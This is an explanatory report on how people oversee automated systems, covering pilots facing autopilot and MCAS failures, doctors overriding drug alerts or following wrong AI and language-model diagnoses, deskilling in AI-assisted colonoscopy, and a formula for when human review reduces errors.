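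The Patriot crews also had to judge how much checking was worthwhile, and the Army had misinformed them about the system's reliability. If they believed what they had been taught, they had little reason to question what the system showed them. If anyone was careless, it was mainly the people who had told the crews to trust it.

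## How do pilots decide when automation fails or misleads them?

Like the Patriot crews, airline pilots sometimes have to decide whether to trust a machine, and they may have to fly the aircraft by hand while they decide. Accident reports describe in detail how pilots have failed at this. Pilots succeed far more often, but few reports describe those flights.

### Losing track of the automation

The out-of-the-loop problem can arise because the person taking over has lost the skill, stopped watching, or watched without thinking. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task in which people worked with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The level of control people had over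 the automation strongly affected how much of that grasp they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought they most likely lost it because they had gone from working things out to passively receiving information.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together American regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, reviewed accident reports from around the world. In more than half, investigators had found that the pilots were out of the loop and unprepared to take control. In about a quarter, the pilots had been overconfident in the automation.

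Pilots can also experience mode confusion, which means misunderstanding which mode an autopilot is in or what that mode will do. In vertical speed mode, for example, an autopilot holds the rate of climb the pilot has chosen. At high altitude the engines have little power to spare, so the autopilot may be able to hold that rate only by letting the aircraft slow down. In 2004, the crew of a small American airliner used this mode to climb to 41,000 feet, where the aircraft was dangerously slow, and it crashed. An autopilot can also change modes without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft cannot stay on its planned descent path.

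The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Human Factors Team (1996), set up after an accident at Nagoya, had already drawn attention to such problems. Manufacturers then improved some displays, and some airlines told pilots to call out every mode change. But the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group still found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. Observers on ordinary flights also saw crews make all the required callouts and still become confused. The crews who avoided confusion had thought ahead about what each mode would do, which fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation.

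### Which flying skills fade?

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Only two said they ever practised with all the main automatic aids off. Yet when the pilots had to fly an arrival that way, they left their course on only 1 of 48 assigned sections. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

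The 16 pilots had much more trouble without the computer that normally keeps track of the route. They could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

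The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. When an altimeter began to lag, every pilot noticed something wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until a stall warning sounded. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, so the pilot must lower the nose. Fourteen pilots did so at the first warning. Half of the group had at most two stall warnings before solving the problem, and the others had between 4 and 13.

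Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to have more navigation errors and stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when the automation is on lose the habit of following it. But because the study tested only 16 pilots, once each, it can't show whether wandering thoughts caused the errors or how skilled the pilots had been before. In an earlier experiment, published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer retested people after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated.

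The copilot in the simulator test was not allowed to point out problems, which made the test harder than a real flight. But pilots in an experiment expect something to go wrong, and that may have made it easier.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain was resting while two copilots flew the Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

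BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which searchers found on the seabed almost two years later. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The other copilot noticed that they had lost the speed readings and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. About 15 seconds into the warning, the speed displays agreed again, so the original fault had lasted only about a minute. By then the aircraft was near its peak altitude of about 38,000 feet, and it soon began to fall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not identify the stall either. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft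 hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

The automation had stopped flying the aircraft because it no longer had reliable speed readings. It had not chosen a wrong action. BEA explains that the remaining control system would have kept the aircraft almost level without any forward or backward movement of the stick. The pilot needed to make only moderate movements at that moment, mainly to keep the wings level. But BEA also found that the displays and the crew's training helped explain why they acted as they did.

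| What the crew did | What may have led them to do it |
|---|---|
| Pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected | Surprise, turbulence, fear of flying too fast, and no practice in flying by hand at high altitude |
| Did not follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed | A series of messages that did not identify the cause, and simulator training in which pilots already knew what would fail |
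| Kept the nose up during the stall warning | A flight director display that called for a nose-up position, earlier brief warnings that seemed unreliable, and stall training only at low altitude |
| Did not recognise the stall as the aircraft fell | A warning that stopped during the stall when the measured speeds became invalid, then returned when the pilot lowered the nose |

The crew's early mistakes and the misleading displays also made each other worse. The procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching off the flight director. The crew did not follow it, so the flight director's steering crossbars kept reappearing and may have encouraged the pilot to hold the nose up. BEA can only infer what he was thinking from the recordings and his actions, so it often describes its explanations as possible or likely.

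Most of the pilots in Casner's simulator lowered the nose when they heard a stall warning, so false speed readings do not make every pilot pull up. But half the pilots struggled to solve the problem, and nearly all of them had already slowed down too much.

### When the automation is wrong

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false sensor readings. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

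The system, MCAS, was meant to make the aircraft easier to handle when its wings met the air at a steep angle. It lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the high reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

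On the Lion Air flight, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed two switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor, and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still tilted towards a dive, so they had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

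Both crews were on the loop, and Boeing's safety analysis depended on pilots to stop MCAS if it acted wrongly. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise a false movement, counter it with the normal controls, adjust the stabilizer immediately, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

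Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that caused the movement in the accidents. That reading also made the captain's control column shake as a stall warning and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to recognise the stabilizer problem among several others that the test pilots did not face. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots' responses.

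Because Boeing expected pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS quickly, it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Engineers use this rating to decide how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training should be, so the lower rating allowed Boeing to build a less reliable system.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to describe the symptoms in the flight manual and instruct pilots to cut power to the stabilizer motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later. Endsley (2019), testifying for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, told Congress that training cannot make up for poor design in the long run. In an experiment she cited, which recreated another accident involving automation, 10 of 12 pilots made the same mistake as the original crew.

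### The crew that landed

Another crew had faced the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight. The captain's column shook from take-off until landing, the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After countering it several times, the crew noticed that the stabilizer was moving automatically. The captain cut power to its motor. When he restored power, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew the rest of the way adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

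Restoring the power briefly was risky, but it showed the captain that the automatic movement was causing the problem. With the motor off, MCAS could no longer lower the nose. The crew saved the aircraft, though NTSB notes that even they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Their success shows that a crew could respond correctly, but it does not show that designers could rely on crews to do so.

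After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light for another system. The NTSB's account of this conversation does not mention the stabilizer. The next crew took off in the same aircraft with the fault still present. A full explanation of how the first crew had solved the problem might have helped them.

Pilots have also rescued aircraft when no checklist fitted the problem. In 2005, a software fault caused a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 to suddenly leave its normal flight path near Perth. Its computers were using data from an accelerometer, a motion sensor, already known to be faulty. The aircraft's manuals gave the crew no specific instructions for this. The PARC/CAST group lists the incident among the rare cases in which pilots had to rely on their own knowledge, skill and experience.

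### What accident files leave out

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, note that accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents. Some people have used this figure to argue for reducing or eliminating the pilot's role. But accidents are a small and unrepresentative sample of flights, because they leave out nearly all the flights on which someone prevented an accident.

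Suppose crews face 1,000 malfunctions that would each cause a crash if nobody acted. They correct 990, and ten aircraft crash. If investigators find crew errors in eight of those ten crashes, they will report human error in 80% of accidents, even though the crews prevented 99% of the possible crashes. To measure pilots' reliability, researchers also need to know about the 990 flights that landed safely.

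Airlines send trained observers on ordinary flights to collect some of this information. The PARC/CAST group reports that aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of these flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only 10% of the flights went exactly as the crew had originally planned and entered in the computer. Malfunctions played a part in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, but only 15% of the accidents. The group describes those incidents as cases in which pilots successfully dealt with the malfunction.

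The pilots' union ALPA has used such figures to estimate how often pilots help. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), it combines the 20% figure with a rate of one accident per 629,000 successful jet flights between 2007 and 2016. It calculates that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. The calculation works if human error contributes to 80% of accidents:

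629,000 ÷ 0.8 × 0.2 = 157,250 interventions

But not all of these interventions prevented accidents. Some malfunctions are as minor as a faulty backup system, and an automatic system might have handled some of the others equally well. Nobody knows how many interventions prevented an accident, but if only one in 1,000 did, pilots would still have prevented about 157 accidents for each one to which human error contributed. ALPA has an interest in showing that airlines need pilots, although the observers' data support its main point that accident files leave out most of what pilots do.

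Pilots also take unnecessary risks on ordinary flights without causing harm. When an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise poorly set up for landing, the crew are normally supposed to abandon the approach. On the observed flights, they did so only 3% of the time. Of these approaches, 87% ended in normal landings and 10% in safe landings that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly too far along the runway. Studying only safe outcomes or only accidents therefore gives an incomplete picture of how well pilots decide.

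### Changes in training and design

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It wanted manufacturers to consider all the alerts a fault could produce before assuming that pilots would respond correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions, and to require displays that help pilots identify the most urgent action. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

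The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle sensors and push the nose down only once each time they show a steep angle. Comparing the sensors prevents the false activation that caused both accidents, so pilots no longer have to recognise and correct it. The FAA also required MAX pilots to complete simulator training.

Training has changed more gradually. The PARC/CAST group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise flying by hand. *Recommendation 16-10*, from ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, followed up the group's work with proposals for airline policies. In 2022, the FAA published guidance on flying by hand and monitoring automation. But some newer routes require such precise flying that pilots must use the autopilot, which leaves them fewer chances to practise flying by hand.

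Flying by hand more often may also do little for the skills that fade fastest. Casner and colleagues found that pilots needed more help with keeping track of the flight and diagnosing failures than with flying by hand. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better in the simulator than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. BEA similarly criticises Air France's simulator sessions, because pilots who know what is coming do not experience the surprise that can disrupt a crew's teamwork.

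Airlines can't rehearse every possible failure, but pilots can use one response for many of them. The PARC/CAST group says that training pilots to manage the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it is flying) and engine power can be very effective when sensors fail. Pilots who know a safe combination of the two for level flight can set it without a reliable speed reading, which gives them time to find out what went wrong.

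## How well do clinicians judge automated advice?

A hospital doctor may have to judge automated advice dozens of times a day. Doctors dismiss most computer warnings about the drugs they prescribe, including some they should act on. But they often accept a program's suggested diagnosis even when it is wrong. Most of the evidence about diagnosis comes from laboratory experiments in which no patient was at risk, so doctors may behave differently in clinics.

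### How a drug-safety alert works

When a doctor enters a prescription on a computer, the software checks the patient's record for allergies, other drugs that could interact with the new one, and conditions such as poor kidney function that call for a smaller dose. If it finds one, it shows an alert. The doctor can then change or cancel the prescription, or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

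Prescribing alerts reverse the usual approval step, because the doctor makes the proposal and the software flags possible problems with it. The doctor still decides, and can err by overriding a correct alert or by abandoning a good prescription because of a false one.

Simple rules produce many alerts that don't matter. If combining two drugs can lower blood pressure too far, the software may warn about them every time, even when the patient has taken both safely for years.

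### How often do doctors override alerts?

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies published between 2000 and early 2019 and found average override rates ranging from 46% to 96%. A later study of two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found that prescribers overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, often without giving a reason.

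Researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by comparing the patient's chart with treatment guidelines. Across the studies in the review, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Doctors most often explained that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that they would monitor the patient, which protects the patient only if the monitoring is done.

One of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of outpatient alert. The last column of the table combines the two percentages to show how many in every 100 alerts were inappropriately overridden.

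| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but the researchers judged nearly all the allergy overrides appropriate and nearly all the kidney overrides inappropriate. A hospital that recorded only override rates would not notice this difference.

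Whether an override is judged appropriate also depends on who judges it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the same three years, 2009 to 2011, at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. It classed 68% of overrides of drug interaction alerts as appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study. Yet it sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, and the practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Both should have made appropriate overrides less common. The two studies probably covered different drug combinations or applied different standards.

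There is less evidence about harm. Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined whether inappropriate overrides led to more harmful drug effects. The review's table lists an increase in all five but doesn't give its size. In the Harvard practices, researchers judged 158 of the 496 sampled overrides inappropriate. Of these, 45 put patients at greater risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, 34 of serotonin syndrome (a toxic excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerves), and 26 of heart damage. These figures count risky prescriptions, and many of the patients may not have been harmed.

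### When the alerts are at fault

A high override rate can mean that most alerts are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A doctor who judged every alert perfectly would have dismissed about 88% of them. Hospitals had used the program without recognising how poorly it performed, partly because doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time.

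The number of alerts matters too. The Saudi hospitals' software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. At that rate, a doctor who enters 40 orders a day gets about 129 alerts, and spending a minute on each would take more than two hours. Many of the alerts were for duplicate drugs, although a patient may need two strengths of the same drug or be changing from one drug to another.

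Poly and colleagues name irrelevant, repetitive alerts as one of the main reasons for inappropriate overrides. After many unhelpful alerts, clinicians pay less attention to new ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Similarly, observers in the laboratory reported a smaller share of targets when targets were rare. A doctor who has dismissed the same warning 20 times has good reason to expect the next one to be useless, and may dismiss it before noticing that it names a different drug.

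### Fewer alerts, ranked alerts and hard stops

The Harvard practices had removed many unimportant interaction alerts, and their prescribers accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. In the Saudi hospitals, prescribers overrode all but 5% of their alerts. The difference is consistent with doctors paying more attention when they get fewer alerts, but the two places also differed in their patients, software and types of alert. A better test would remove some alerts in randomly chosen wards of the same hospital.

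Removing alerts is risky because some of them would have mattered. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 alerts are important and that doctors act on half of those 50. The hospital then removes 800 unimportant alerts and, by mistake, five important ones. To prevent as much harm as before, doctors must now act on at least 56% of the remaining 45 important alerts, which is a small improvement given that they receive about four-fifths fewer alerts overall.

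It is less clear which alerts to remove. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with allergy alerts, among others, because most allergy overrides in the reviewed studies were appropriate. But in the Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were among those that prescribers most often overrode inappropriately. A hospital therefore needs to check its own overrides before it switches off any alerts.

Poly and colleagues also recommend ranking alerts by how much harm they could prevent. The software could then interrupt the doctor for serious dangers and show minor ones at the side of the screen. For the worst dangers, a hospital can use a hard stop, which blocks the prescription and takes the final decision away from the doctor. Poly and colleagues think hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use them sparingly.

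Judging by Nanji's figures, hard stops would do more good than harm for kidney alerts, but more harm than good for allergy alerts. In every 100 kidney alerts, a hard stop would have prevented about 69 inappropriate overrides and blocked 9 appropriate ones. In every 100 allergy alerts, it would have prevented 6 inappropriate overrides and blocked 71 appropriate ones, leaving some patients without a drug they needed.

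### Accepting wrong advice

A suggested diagnosis can mislead doctors, unlike an alert they ignore. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

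Radiologists at all three levels of experience rated 80% to 82% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced radiologists 25%, and very experienced radiologists 46%.

The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but the effect may not be the same size in clinics. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with the systems clinics use, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The experiment also doesn't show how they would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion.

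In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' typical detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked without it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment also missed events that their aid failed to announce.

Doctors may be misled as easily by people as by AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and said it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

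### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors now also consult large language models, AI systems that can respond to a whole case in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

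Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points before adjustment. Physicians with flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76% of cases compared with 91% for the other group.

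All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The course evidently did not fully protect them from incorrect advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. It also had no group without AI advice. As in the mammography experiment, the AI's errors were much more frequent than a doctor would expect from a useful tool.

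### Do experts judge advice better than novices?

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but it can also make doctors reject correct ones. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI system's diagnosis, and could then change their answer. When the two diagnoses differed, professors accepted the AI's 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors rejected 26 suggestions and gave the wrong diagnosis in 15 of those cases, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of the 15.

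Across 1,300 assessments in that study, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so bad advice can't explain most of the new errors. Looking at the image again may have led some clinicians to doubt a correct diagnosis.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors who examined patients' images for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI suggestions and made the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision even though the AI supported it. Non-experts were more likely to use correct advice to correct a mistake.

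Good advice also tends to help less experienced people more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The gains were much smaller when the models' answers were biased. Both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice may therefore be greatest when a hospital gives such a tool to its newest doctors.

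Researchers can overestimate how much wrong advice misleads people if they give it on harder cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, with made-up AI advice that was right for 18 and wrong for three. They did worse on those three images even before they saw any advice. The gap widened once they saw it, so the advice probably did some harm, but the final gap also includes the difference that was there before.

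### Do explanations and citations help?

An explanation might let a doctor check the machine's reasoning or make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

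| Advice from GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy over working alone | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first on the list | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was right when the diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when they saw the list, perhaps because it looked like the careful comparison of diagnoses that doctors learn to make.

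Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. In cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still favoured it.

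Citations should be easier to check than reasoning, because the doctor can read the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. They also judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer.

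Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. But their use of the advice depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician at first wrong | Adopted CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Adopted it in 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician at first right | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Kept it in 23 of 25 (92%) |

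Checking citations was a sensible strategy because CORA's answers were correct much more often when its citations supported them. The strategy failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. But the bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to think that a source supported it.

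### Warnings about particular cases

A warning may work better if it identifies the advice most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

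The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, adding the word "Verify" to every message made no significant difference. The word appeared whether the advice was right or wrong, so it didn't help people decide when to check.

The traffic light was in effect a second opinion, so the trial can't separate the effect of drawing attention to a case from that of the extra information. The light would help less if the other models made the same mistake. When advice is nearly always right, most red lights might be false alarms, and doctors could come to ignore them as they ignore drug alerts.

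### Evidence from clinics

Trials with real patients are more reassuring about AI in breast screening than the experiments with wrong suggestions. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readings. AI support raised the number of cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that were found between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

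Radiologists in the trial may still have followed some wrong suggestions, but the AI was right often enough that its help outweighed any such errors. The laboratory studies, however, deliberately used many cases in which the AI was wrong, so their results can still help predict what might happen if a clinic's system began to fail.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial in clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a language model's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA from the notes of doctors who did not. There were also no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so it doesn't show what the doctors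 would have done with a bad assessment.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

A colonoscopy lets a doctor examine the large bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, this marking raised by 8.1 percentage points the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma.

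In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who were used to AI performed without it. They used data from four Polish centres where the AI was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI in the three months after. If the AI caused that fall, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients in every 1,000.

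In the second period, the adenoma detection rate with AI was 25.3%. A trial covering only those three months would have appeared to show that AI raised detection by about three points, even though the rate had been 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI in this way. But the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

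The researchers could not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference. A heavier workload is harder to rule out as the cause. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose by 74%. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

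Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and an unusually high rate in one period is often followed by a lower one by chance alone. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, though these were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the AI. By the same argument, they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less thoroughly because they had grown used to the AI's prompts. An earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

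### What happened when the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel's lining) at least 5 mm across.

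| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither their performance nor that of the experienced doctors differed significantly from its starting level. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a modest decline but excludes one as large as the Polish study's main estimate.

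The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors used AI only on some days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. But their study did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a drop in detection of these small polyps. Inexperienced doctors also had many months to improve, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

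Other follow-ups are also fairly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. An editorial on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. Their study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

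Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, propose that doctors do a minimum amount of work without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand. They also suggest occasionally switching the AI off without notice to see whether doctors can manage safely. These proposals are based on experience in aviation and medicine, not on a trial. Regular work without AI would at least let hospitals see a fall in detection as it happened, whereas the Polish researchers had to reconstruct the fall they found from old examination reports.

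## When does adding a human approver reduce errors?

A person who reviews a machine's proposals corrects some mistakes but also introduces errors by overruling some correct proposals. Whether the review reduces errors overall depends on how often the machine is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell wrong proposals from right ones.

### Errors before and after review

Call the machine's error rate e. The approver's detection rate, d, is the share of the machine's wrong proposals that the approver catches and puts right. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of its right proposals that the approver replaces with wrong ones. After review, the remaining errors are those the approver missed plus those the approver added:

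error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps if the approver removes more errors than they add, so that e × d is larger than (1 − e) × f. Rearranging this gives a threshold for the machine's error rate:

review reduces errors if e > f ÷ (d + f)

Suppose an approver catches half of the wrong proposals and spoils 2% of the right ones. Adding the approver then reduces errors only if more than about 3.8% of proposals are wrong (0.02 ÷ 0.52).

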